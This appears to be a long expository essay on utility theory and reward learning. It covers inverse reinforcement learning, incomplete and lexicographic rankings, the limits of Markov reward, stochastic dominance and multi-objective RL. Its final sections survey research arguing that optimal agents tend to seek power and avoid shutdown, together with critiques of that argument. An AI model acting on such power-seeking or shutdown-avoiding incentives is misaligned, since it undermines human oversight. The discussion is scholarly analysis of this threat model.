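Mistakes can fill this gap if they follow a known pattern. A common assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, is that an agent chooses better actions more often, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If this is exactly right, the frequency of each mistake determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and therefore determines the whole ranking of policies. Researchers make a similar assumption when they ask people which of two courses of events is better. If the discounted sums of rewards are G₁ and G₂, the probability that a person picks the second is

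exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Someone who picks the second 99% of the time must then see a larger difference than someone who picks it 60% of the time. A judge who never made mistakes would reveal only the order. So Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons carry more information than perfect ones, but this depends on the noise having precisely the assumed form.

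Reward functions that agree in the environment where the observer collected the data can disagree in another. Suppose the alternative to the walk is to stay at home for a reward of 6. While rain and sunshine are equally likely, staying at home is better under both reward functions. If the walker moves to a place where it always rains, the walk is worth 4 under one function and 8 under the other, so staying at home is better under the first and walking is better under the second. Observing more behaviour in the original environment could not have shown which function was correct. In general, an inferred function may assign any expected reward to actions whose consequences differ between the two environments.

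The observer's assumptions about how people choose can also be wrong. To measure the resulting errors, Skalse and Abate use a scale from 0, for two reward functions that rank all policies in the same order, to 1, for two that rank them in opposite orders. Comparing the functions' raw values would be a poor measure, because R and 1,000R have very different values but give the same ranking, while 0.001R and −0.001R have almost identical values but give opposite rankings.

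On this scale, an observer who assumes a slightly wrong discount factor can make an error of about 0.5, however small the mistake. Potential shaping explains why. Adding γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the rewards makes no difference to an agent with the discount factor γ₁. For an agent with the discount factor γ₂, the same addition amounts to harmless shaping plus an extra reward of

(γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

for arriving in s′. Φ can be as large as one likes, so this extra reward can outweigh everything else even if γ₁ and γ₂ are almost equal. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for an observer who is slightly wrong about where actions lead. A wrong β, by contrast, does no harm to the inferred ranking.

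These worst cases show that a nearly correct model of choice can still lead to large errors, but not that such errors are typical. An observer who could rule out strange reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true function was not among them. A longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), also cites experiments from 2021 in which more accurate models of human choice led to smaller errors.

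The usual models of choice tend to assume a constant discount factor and indifference to risk, but psychologists find that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future and often care about risk. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to learn both a person's goal and the correct model of how they choose from the same behaviour. Any claim about someone's goal therefore includes a claim about how well they pursue it. For example, a losing chess player's moves could come from trying to win and playing badly, or from trying to lose and playing well.

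### Priorities without trade-offs

Every complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of options has a utility function that represents it, but some rankings of infinite sets do not. Suppose someone judges cars first by safety, and considers comfort only when two cars are equally safe. Philosophers and economists call such a ranking lexicographic, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. If safety and comfort can each take any value from 0 to 1, the ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954.

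To see why, suppose such a function u existed. At each level of safety, the most comfortable car is better than the least comfortable one, so there is a gap between their utilities. The gaps for two levels of safety cannot overlap, because the least comfortable car at the higher level is better than the most comfortable car at the lower one. Every gap contains a fraction, so each level of safety would have a fraction of its own. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so u cannot exist.

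In practice nobody distinguishes infinitely many levels of safety. If safety comes in whole points, the function "safety plus half of comfort" gives the right order. But with gambles, three outcomes are enough to bring the problem back. Let A be a journey with an accident, B a safe but uncomfortable journey, and C a safe and comfortable one. Someone who puts safety strictly first prefers B to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of an accident. If A has utility 0 and C has utility 1, the utility of B would have to be higher than every number below 1 but still lower than 1. No such number exists, and the ranking violates the continuity axiom.

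Most people would cross a street for ten dollars despite the small risk, which suggests that few live by such priorities. The ranking is still coherent, and anyone can write it down exactly by giving each outcome two numbers and comparing the second numbers only when the first are equal. Abel and Ho list lexicographic goals among those that ordinary reward functions cannot express.

### Gaps

A utility function also can't represent someone who has left a pair of options unranked. The choice between the army and the church was one example. The philosopher Ruth Chang bases a more ambitious claim on a similar case, and Goodman (2021) presents and defends that claim in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. A diner who cares only about taste has tried the apple pie and the lemon sorbet, and finds neither tastier than the other. Whipped cream would improve the pie, but may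 not make it tastier than the sorbet. By the same reasoning as in the example of extra army pay, the pie is neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good.

One explanation is that the diner doesn't know enough. Chang replies that the diner has tasted both desserts and is the authority on their own taste. Another is that taste has no units, but people often rank things without units. Few would struggle to choose between falling in love and watching television, for example. A third is that the desserts are not comparable. Chang objects that people facing hard choices sometimes rationally conclude that they have more reason to take one option than the other, which they couldn't do if comparison were impossible. She concludes that two things can be related in a fourth way, besides one being better, worse or equal, which she calls being "on a par".

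Any two numbers are either equal or one is higher, so numbers have no fourth relation that could represent parity. Parity also doesn't behave like equality. The pie with cream is on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet is on a par with the plain pie, yet the pie with cream is better than the plain pie. This makes it harder to infer goals from behaviour. An observer who sees a diner choose plain pie over sorbet, and assumes the diner has a utility function, will predict that the diner would also choose pie with cream over sorbet. Goodman points out that if the desserts are on a par, choosing the plain pie did not show that it was even as good as the sorbet.

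A sceptic could say that "tastier" is just vague, like "bald", so the boundaries between the usual three relations are blurred and there is no fourth. Even then, a single utility function would be more precise than the diner's own judgements. Goodman goes further and argues that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices, because it needs a function to optimise. Parity alone does not establish this. It rules out representing the diner's values by a single function, but a machine could store a ranking with gaps, for instance as a set of utility functions that must all agree before it ranks one option above another.

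### Loops

Circular rankings would be a more serious obstacle. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that what matters in a comparison can depend on what one is comparing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three cars. Speed is the most salient feature when someone compares A with B, and B is at least as fast. Safety is most salient for B and C, and C is at least as safe. But beauty is most salient for A and C, and A may be more beautiful. The person then finds B at least as good as A, C at least as good as B, and A better than C. A utility function would need

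u(A) ≤ u(B) ≤ u(C) < u(A)

which is impossible.

Broome, who holds that no comparative can be circular, replies that if the other car changes how the person perceives A, a full description of the option should include that. "A next to B" and "A next to C" are then different options, and there is no loop. If the other car doesn't change how the person perceives A, A's desirability should stay the same. But if a change in the comparison always counts as a change in the option, no pattern of preferences could ever count against transitivity. Wedgwood's objection to redescribing the army career applies here too.

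The money pump gives anyone who trades a good reason to avoid circular preferences. But it doesn't show that the cars themselves can't be better than one another in a circle, and that possibility is what Temkin and Broome disagree about.

Groups can have circular rankings even if none of their members do. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) considers pooled judgements of three responses, in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in two thirds of comparisons. This happens if a third of the judges rank the responses 1, 2, 3, another third 2, 3, 1, and the rest 3, 1, 2. Under the model of noisy comparisons above, with β equal to 1, winning two thirds of the time requires a reward that is higher by about 0.69. Going round the circle, the three differences would have to add up to about 2.08. But for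 any reward function r they add up to zero:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0

No reward function can fit all three results, and collecting more judgements from the same people would not help.

### Rankings that no reward function expresses

A ranking of policies can be finite, complete and transitive and still match no reward function, because rewards score each step separately. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine that Alice knows how she wants an agent, Bob, to behave and looks for rewards that would make him do it. She may have in mind a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of courses of events. For each of these, they prove that some wishes in some environments have no suitable reward function.

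Suppose Alice wants Bob to cross a grid by moving in a single direction, whichever he chooses, and Bob's state is his position. If her reward function gives "always left" and "always up" the highest possible value, then moving left and moving up are both optimal on every square, so a zigzag that mixes the two is also optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that, in general, a reward function can make a set of policies the optimal ones only if the set consists of all the policies that choose, in each state, from a fixed list of allowed actions. So no reward function can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be just as good.

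Such wishes are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every case, some of the sets had no reward function. The share that did have one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. But Alice needs to know which environment Bob will work in, because a wish may have a reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them.

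As Abel and Ho report, Bowling and colleagues proved that a step-by-step reward function can represent preferences over policies if and only if those preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth axiom requires that putting the same step in front of two possible futures shrinks the difference between them by the discount factor and changes nothing else. Alice's wish violates this axiom because whether she wants Bob to go left or up from a given square depends on how he got there.

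She could solve this problem by including Bob's last move in the description of his state and penalising him for turning. Reward machines generalise this idea by giving the reward function a small memory. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives by the policy rankings each can express. Reward machines, formulas of temporal logic (which use terms such as "always" and "until") and long-run average rewards can each express some ranking that the other two cannot. A few very general methods can express everything that less general ones can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can optimise the resulting objectives in general.

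Objectives that concern totals have the same difficulty. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes three workers who share three tasks involving toxic substances. A day on the worst task gives the most skilled worker a dose of about 17.5, the second 28 and the third 56. Harm rises steeply at around 25 in a day and at around 400 in a month. If the most skilled worker always does the worst task, nobody's average daily dose exceeds 25, but that worker accumulates about 525 in thirty days. Sharing the task would reduce this total but expose someone else to 28 or 56 in a day. A reward based only on each day's doses ignores the monthly total, unless the state includes a running count. Mertens and colleagues find that applying the harm function to days, months or long-run averages leads to different schedules, and argue that a responsible employer needs to consider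 all three together.

### Twelve orderings out of 24

A small example shows how much a reward function can leave out. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes an environment with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. Action 0 leads to state 0, and action 1 leads to state 1. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.5. Four policies involve no randomness: always go to 0, always go to 1, always stay in the current state, and always switch states.

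A policy's value depends on its visit counts, which measure how often, on discounted average, it takes each action in each state. Take the policy of always going to 0. If it starts in state 0, it takes action 0 there for ever, which counts as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If it starts in state 1, it takes action 0 there once, which counts as 1, and then takes action 0 in state 0 for ever, which counts as ½ + ¼ + … = 1. Averaging the two starts gives 1.5 for action 0 in state 0, and 0.5 for action 0 in state 1. The value is the sum of the visit counts, each multiplied by its reward. Writing R(s, a) for the reward for action a in state s, the four values are:

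| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Go to 0 | 1.5 R(0,0) + 0.5 R(1,0) |
| Go to 1 | 0.5 R(0,1) + 1.5 R(1,1) |
| Stay | R(0,0) + R(1,1) |
| Switch | R(0,1) + R(1,0) |

There are 24 ways to rank four policies without ties, but Skalse and colleagues found by computer that only 12 of them have a reward function. The table shows why some are impossible. Whatever the rewards are,

½ (Go to 0 + Go to 1) = ¾ Stay + ¼ Switch

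where each name stands for the policy's value. If "go to 0" and "go to 1" were both better than "stay" and "switch", the left side would be larger than the right. If they were both worse, it would be smaller. This excludes eight orderings, and the uneven weights on the right exclude another four.

Geometry explains the number 12. Each policy's visit counts are the coordinates of a point. There are four counts, but the points all lie in one plane, because a policy can vary only two things: how likely it is to choose action 1 in state 0, and how likely it is to choose it in state 1. A reward function picks out a direction in this plane, and ranks the policies by how far their points lie along it. As the direction turns, two policies swap places whenever the line between their points is at right angles to it. The six pairs of points give six lines, no two of them parallel, so each pair swaps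 at its own moment, twice in a full turn. That makes 12 swaps and therefore 12 orderings. Half a turn passes through these six:

| Worst to best | Next pair to swap |
|---|---|
| Go to 0, Switch, Stay, Go to 1 | Switch and Stay |
| Go to 0, Stay, Switch, Go to 1 | Switch and Go to 1 |
| Go to 0, Stay, Go to 1, Switch | Go to 0 and Stay |
| Stay, Go to 0, Go to 1, Switch | Go to 0 and Go to 1 |
| Stay, Go to 1, Go to 0, Switch | Stay and Go to 1 |
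| Go to 1, Stay, Go to 0, Switch | Go to 0 and Switch |

The last swap produces the first ordering in reverse, and the other half of the turn passes through the remaining reversals.

The 12 missing orderings don't violate any axiom of expected utility. A utility function that scores whole courses of events, rather than single steps, can produce all 24. For example, starting in state 1 and then remaining in state 0 happens only under "go to 0", so changing the utility of that course of events moves this policy up or down without affecting the others. Someone who thinks that both "go" policies are better than staying or switching has a clear ranking, but no reward function can represent it. A person with strict priorities may have no utility function either, but can still call one outcome better than another because they have a ranking.

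## Which comparisons hold for many utility functions at once?

People with different rankings may still agree about a particular pair of options. But for any two different prospects, some utility function ranks them one way and another ranks them the other way. Let p and q be the prospects, written as lists of probabilities for the same outcomes, and let the utility of each outcome be the difference between its two probabilities, uᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ. Then

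EU(p) − EU(q) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)uᵢ = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² > 0

so p is better under u, and q is better under −u.

Suppose the choice is between 100 for sure and an even chance of 0 or 250. The recipe gives 100 a utility of 1, and gives 0 and 250 a utility of −0.5 each. Someone with this utility function likes 100 best and is indifferent between 0 and 250. If the signs are reversed, 100 becomes the worst of the three outcomes. Both sets of preferences are strange, but they satisfy all four axioms of expected utility.

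The proof also works for policies, with visit counts in place of probabilities and rewards in place of utilities. If the rewards equal the first policy's visit counts minus the second's, the first policy has the higher value, and if the signs of those rewards are reversed, the second does. The only exception is policies with identical visit counts, which tie under every reward function. Any agreement about which of two options is better therefore depends on excluding some utility or reward functions, which means assuming something about what people or machines want.

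### Gambles over money

A modest assumption is that everyone prefers more money to less, though people may disagree about how much each extra unit is worth. Suppose a red ticket pays 100 if a coin lands heads and 50 if it lands tails, while a blue ticket pays 80 on heads and 40 on tails. The red ticket is better whichever way the coin lands. Decision theorists call this statewise dominance, which means that one option's outcome is at least as good as the other's in every state of the world and better in at least one. The odds don't matter as long as the choice of ticket doesn't affect the coin.

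A green ticket pays 40 on heads and 80 on tails. The red ticket does not dominate it statewise, because green pays more on tails. But if the coin is fair, green and blue both offer an even chance of 40 or 80, so anyone who cares only about the amount should still choose red.

This is an example of first-order stochastic dominance. One prospect dominates another in this sense if, for every amount z, it offers at least as high a chance of more than z. The red ticket is certain to pay more than 40, and the green one has only a half chance of doing so. Both have a half chance of paying more than 50. Only the red ticket can pay more than 80. The difference in expected utility is

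½(u(100) − u(80)) + ½(u(50) − u(40))

and neither bracket can be negative if u is increasing, which here means that it never falls as the amount rises.

The test works because an increasing function is a sum of steps, or comes as close to one as we like. A step at z assigns 0 to amounts up to z and 1 to larger amounts, so its expected value is the chance of getting more than z. If one prospect has the higher chance at every z, it wins on every step and therefore on their sum. If it has a lower chance at some z, the step at that z is itself an increasing function that ranks it lower. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, express the first half of this argument as an integral. If F(z) is the chance of getting at most z, then

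EU(X) − EU(Y) = ∫ u′(z)(F_Y(z) − F_X(z)) dz

which cannot be negative when u′ is never negative and F_X is never above F_Y.

First-order dominance assumes that only the amount matters. If tails meant a drought in which a farmer badly needed money, the green ticket's 80 on tails might be worth more to the farmer than anything the red ticket offers. The farmer's outcomes would then have to include the weather as well as the amount. Statewise dominance would still favour red over blue, because it compares the two tickets within each kind of weather.

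This test doesn't rank the sure 100 against the even chance of 0 or 250, because the sure sum is more likely to exceed 50 and the gamble is more likely to exceed 200. Considering a narrower class of utility functions can settle more cases. A function is concave if each extra unit of money adds no more utility than the one before. Cramer's square root and Bernoulli's logarithm are increasing and concave, and so is u(x) = x, where every unit adds the same utility.

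If one prospect second-order stochastically dominates another, its expected utility is at least as high under every increasing concave utility function. Dominance here means that, for any target, the dominant prospect's expected shortfall is no larger than the other's. The shortfall is the amount by which the payment falls below the target, or zero if the payment reaches it.

| Target | Expected shortfall of 100 for sure | Of an even chance of 50 or 150 | Of an even chance of 0 or 250 |
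|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 100 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 250 | 150 | 150 | 125 |

The sure 100 dominates an even chance of 50 or 150, since its shortfall is never larger, whatever the target. Under u(x) = x the two tie at 100, and under √x the sure 100 is better, with a utility of 10 against about 9.7. Someone with the utility function x², which is not concave, would take the gamble, with 12,500 against 10,000. The even chance of 0 or 250 is unranked against the sure 100, because its shortfall is larger for low targets and smaller for a target of 250. No ranking of that pair could hold for the whole class, since u(x) = x and √x both belong to it and rank the pair differently.

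Shortfalls have the same role here as steps did above, because every increasing concave function is approximately a sum of functions that rise steadily up to some target and then stay flat. The economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1970 that, for prospects with equal averages, second-order dominance means that adding noise to the better prospect produces the worse one. For example, if a coin toss decides whether to add 50 to the sure 100 or subtract 50 from it, the result is the even chance of 50 or 150.

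### Incomplete rankings as agreement

Each kind of dominance turns a class of utility functions into a ranking with gaps, by calling one prospect at least as good as another only when every function in the class agrees. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that one can also go in the other direction. Suppose a ranking of prospects satisfies transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, and counts every prospect as at least as good as itself, but may leave some pairs unranked. When the list of outcomes is finite, there is then a set U of utility functions such that

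p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

where E_p[u] is the expected value of u under p. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, traces the idea back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who mentioned it without working out the details.

The set could describe a committee that acts only when its members are unanimous, or one person who is unsure of their own future tastes. Suppose someone considers u(x) = x and u(x) = √x equally reasonable, and ranks one option above another only if it has higher expected utility under both. This person cannot rank the sure 100 against the chance of 0 or 250. But they can rank a sure 130 above that gamble, because its expected utility is higher under the first function (130 to 125) and under the second (about 11.4 to 7.9). A set of two functions can also represent the person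 choosing between the army and the church, if the army has higher utility under one, the church has higher utility under the other, and extra army pay raises the army's utility under both.

Different sets of utility functions can represent the same ranking. Adding x + 3√x to the set above doesn't change the ranking, because this function must agree with x and √x whenever they agree with each other. According to Leonetti, two sets represent the same ranking exactly when they become identical after each is expanded to include every function that can be built from its members by taking positive multiples, sums and limits and adding constants. This is why we only had to check step functions, not all increasing functions.

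Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok left open whether their result holds for gambles with finitely many prizes drawn from an infinite set. Leonetti shows that it does if the possible prizes can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but that it can fail if there are too many to number, as with the points on a line. Leonetti also considers rankings that need not be transitive or continuous. Representing such a ranking takes several sets of utility functions, and p is at least as good as q if each set contains at least one function that ranks p at least as high as q.

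### Several objectives

The designer of a self-driving car has to balance travel time, fuel, comfort and safety, and different passengers would balance them differently. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent a separate reward for each objective, so the return from one run is a list of totals, one for each objective. The agent can learn a range of policies before anyone knows the passenger's utility function, and the passenger can choose one later.

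One policy Pareto dominates another if its average return is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. In *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) distinguish two kinds of policy set that an agent might learn. The Pareto set contains every policy that no other policy dominates. It includes a best policy for every utility function that depends on the average returns and increases with each of them, but it can be too large to learn or search. A coverage set needs only one best policy for each utility function in a chosen class.

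The usual class of utility functions is weighted sums, which can leave out policies that some users would want. Suppose three policies return (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.9, 0.9). None of them Pareto dominates another. If the first objective has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the policies score 2w, 2(1 − w) and 0.9. The larger of the first two scores is always at least 1, so no weights select the third policy. But a user who judges a return by its smaller entry would choose the third policy, because its smaller entry is 0.9 and the others' is 0. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) notes that weighted sums cannot select points where the frontier of undominated returns bends inwards.

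Many systems learn a single policy that takes the user's weights as an input. De las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that an agent with such a policy can ignore the weights and still do well on standard measures. One measure averages the best of all the agent's returns for each set of weights, even if the agent produced those returns when given different weights. They propose checking instead whether giving an objective more weight raises its return. Teoh and colleagues tested leading algorithms across varied versions of the same tasks and found that policies that offered good trade-offs in one version often did not in another.

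### One run or many

An agent could also toss a coin between the first two policies. Call this policy P. It returns (2, 0) or (0, 2) with equal chance, for an average of (1, 1), so it Pareto dominates Q. Yet the user who cares about the smaller entry may have good reason to avoid it:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | (1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9) |
| Utility of the average return | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average utility of single runs | 0 | 0.9 |

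P is better if the user applies the utility function to the average return, a criterion called scalarised expected returns. Q is better if the user applies the function to each run's return and then averages the results, a criterion called expected scalarised returns. The two criteria agree whenever utility is a weighted sum, but may disagree otherwise. In an example from Mertens and colleagues, the first criterion suits a company that processes many videos a day and cares about its average speed and power use. The second suits a patient who will undergo a treatment once. Only the second is expected utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, with each run's return as an outcome.

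Calculating utility for each run, rather than for the average outcome, can also favour the riskier option. Hayes and colleagues compare an even chance of (4, 3) or (2, 3) with a gamble that returns (1, 3) nine times in ten and (10, 2) otherwise. If utility is the sum of the squares of the two entries, the average outcome of the first option has a utility of 18, compared with about 12 for the gamble. But if utility is calculated for each run and then averaged, the gamble scores higher, at 19.4 compared with 19, because the rare 10 is squared before it is averaged with the smaller values.

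So we can't use Pareto dominance between average returns to choose a policy for someone who will run it once and whose utility function is unknown. Hayes and colleagues propose comparing whole distributions of returns instead. For each pair of limits, they calculate the probability that both entries of the return are at or below their limits. One policy dominates another if this probability is never higher for any pair of limits and is lower for at least one pair. They call this expected-scalarised-returns (ESR) dominance, and the policies that no other policy dominates form the ESR set.

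In their test case, an algorithm samples five imaginary vaccines, each with uncertain scores for safety and effectiveness. After about 120,000 simulated trials, it correctly finds that two of them, the first and the third, belong to the ESR set. The third averages 3.8 for safety and 3.5 for effectiveness, while the first averages 3.7 and 1.85, so comparing averages would discard the first. But the third has a safety score of 1 in a fifth of cases and the first never scores below 2, so a patient who wanted above all to avoid a bad reaction would choose the first.

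Hayes and colleagues describe their test as valid for every increasing utility function, but their proof also requires that raising one entry does not make the other more valuable. The smaller-entry function violates this condition, since a high score on one objective is useless without a high score on the other. Suppose X returns (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance, and Y returns (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal chance. The chance that both entries are at most 0 is zero for X and a half for Y, and for every other pair of limits X's chance is no higher than Y's. X therefore dominates Y by the test, even though the average smaller entry is 0 for X and 0.5 for Y.

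A test for all increasing utility functions has to compare the chances of meeting every standard that stays met when a return improves, including joint standards such as "at least 1 on both". The first vaccine passes this stricter test against each of the three discarded ones, because it is at least as likely as they are to meet any such standard.

In *Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models*, Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2022) apply the original test to simulated wind farms. Producing more power puts more stress on a turbine, and each turbine's wake takes energy from the turbines behind it. A farm must obey its contracts and the grid's rules at all times, so good averages are not enough. The number of joint settings grows exponentially with the number of turbines, but each turbine affects only its neighbours. The algorithm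 can therefore process the turbines one by one and discard dominated combinations as it goes.

### Information

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker, whatever their utility function and prior beliefs. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain or sunshine and is right on 90% of rainy days and 90% of sunny days. A radio station passes the forecast on but reverses it at random one day in five, so its listeners get a correct forecast 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. Anyone who hears the forecaster directly could do the same random reversal themselves and then follow any plan the station's listeners could, so the forecaster is at least as useful to everyone as the station.

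By Blackwell's theorem, if every decision-maker finds one source of information at least as useful as another, then someone could produce the second source's signals by adding noise to the first's. Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. Suppose one medical test detects every case of a disease but also gives a false alarm for half of healthy people, while another never gives a false alarm but misses half of the cases. No amount of noise turns either test into the other. A doctor who most fears missing a case has reason to choose the first, and one who most fears treating a healthy person has reason to choose the second.

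The theorem covers every utility function, but it is consistent with the proof about p and q. That proof compares two fixed prospects, whereas a source of information gives someone a set of prospects to choose from, one for each way of responding to its signals. If one set contains another, the best prospect in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller one under any utility function. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the same reasoning to explain a result that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1966. Free information never has negative value for an agent who maximises expected utility, because the agent can always ignore it.

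### Keeping options open

Few real choices add options without taking any away. A machine that keeps running can do things it couldn't do after shutting down, but it may lose the chance to shut down. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies such cases by counting how many reward functions favour each action.

In one example, an agent can either shut down for ever or enter a room with two positions and stay in one of them for ever. It cares only about its long-run average reward. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two positions. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and one of the positions gets it in the other four. So entering the room is optimal for twice as many of these reward functions as shutting down.

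Turner and colleagues generalise this count by shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way. They say that "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, for every starting function, at least as many of its shuffled versions make the first action optimal as make the second optimal.

The theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. Suppose that swapping some states turns everything the agent could do after the second action into things it could do after the first. Then most reward functions favour the first action. To prove this, take any reward function that makes the second action strictly better and exchange the rewards of the swapped states. The result is a reward function that makes the first action strictly better, and each starting function gives a different result, so at least as many reward functions strictly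 favour the first action as the second.

In the game Pac-Man, dying immediately leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other final states reachable. A version of the theorem for long-run average reward implies that most reward functions favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as its ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by taking the value of the best policy for each of many reward functions and averaging those values. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being shut down is worth ½ per step on average, while a free choice between two states is worth ⅔, the expected value of the larger of their two rewards. Because power is an average, a few very favourable reward functions can raise it. They describe an environment in which seeking power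 is not optimal under most reward functions.

They conjecture from these results that optimal agents with long horizons would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that neither the results nor the conjecture shows that such agents would take power over humanity. Money helps with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent may likewise find more options useful without being willing to do anything to get them.

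### Most, by which count?

Shuffling gives every version of a reward function equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be more likely than others in practice, because designers try to choose good ones. Even when we don't know which versions are more likely, a count of them can depend on which function we start from.

Whether most utility functions favour one option over another can depend on how common each kind of function is assumed to be. Tarsney shows this with two options, illustrated here with four outcomes. The first option lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's chance to ½ and leaves the others at ⅙ each. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for three outcomes and 0 for the fourth, should take the first option, because its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6.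 An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, should take the second, because its expected utility is ½ rather than ⅓. Both results hold however the utilities are reassigned among the outcomes, so all versions of the first utility function favour the first option and all versions of the second function favour the second option.

Some comparisons hold despite this difficulty. Tarsney considers agents with random utility functions, under three assumptions: swapping outcomes makes no difference to the probabilities, no region of possible functions has zero probability, and complete indifference has zero probability. If one situation offers all the prospects of another and some new ones, such an agent is more likely to choose the first than the second. If the first extends the second's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose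 it. But if the first contains a shuffled copy of the second's prospects rather than the prospects themselves, plus some extras, the chances may still be equal.

Tarsney concludes that power is a useful goal for many agents but often a poor basis for predicting what they will do, because no measure of power can rank every pair of situations in a way that fits all of them. Predictions based on power are more reliable for an agent with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, since being able to bring about nearly any outcome is attractive under nearly any utility function. They may be of little use in a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other opportunities.

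Thorstad argues that the count also depends on how one divides the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, an imagined large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents would go, then shutting them down safely is easy. If they would not, because one state of counting sheep is much like another, then counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour. One could reply that a count of all shuffled functions does not apply to an agent that gives all of Dreamland's states the same reward, but then the result depends on which functions one includes.

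Thorstad also doubts that shuffled functions are real possibilities for a trained agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a robber's utility function, but that doesn't show he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of shuffled functions that favour a crime, but hardly changes the chance that he would commit one. Similarly, the large number of harmful outcomes might not make a capable machine with reasonably good training any more likely to pursue one.

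Two later papers try to connect the counting argument to agents that people might train. In 2022 Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that the agents need not be optimal, and that it is enough if changing some parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect their choices to many different outcomes. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. Many such goals still differ about situations that didn't come up in training, and they proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their proof needs an assumption about how training selects among the remaining goals, and Thorstad's example of the old lady is a reason to doubt that training selects them as if at random. Tarsney leaves open whether real agents' goals will be close to random, but adds that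 even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

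## Can one utility function be better than another?

For any two different prospects, some utility function favours the first and another favours the second, so which one an agent prefers depends on its utility function. People criticise each other's goals, and designers criticise the goals of their machines, but calling one utility function better than another requires a ranking of utility functions. The least controversial place to look for a standard is among the agent's own preferences, since these may conflict with each other.

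### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a mushroom pizza when the waiter makes three offers:

1. Pineapple instead of mushroom, for a penny. The diner prefers pineapple and pays.
2. Onion instead of pineapple, for nothing. The diner accepts.
3. Mushroom instead of onion, for nothing. The diner accepts.

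The diner ends up with the original mushroom pizza and one penny less. This is worse according to the diner's own preferences, which rank it below keeping both the pizza and the penny, as the diner could have done. Calling it worse doesn't require any claim about which toppings are good or whether thrift is a virtue.

No utility function can represent circular preferences, so the diner's problem is having no utility function rather than having the wrong one. The argument doesn't rule out any utility function. The waiter can't exploit a machine that maximises u or one that maximises −u, even though the two machines rank outcomes in opposite orders.

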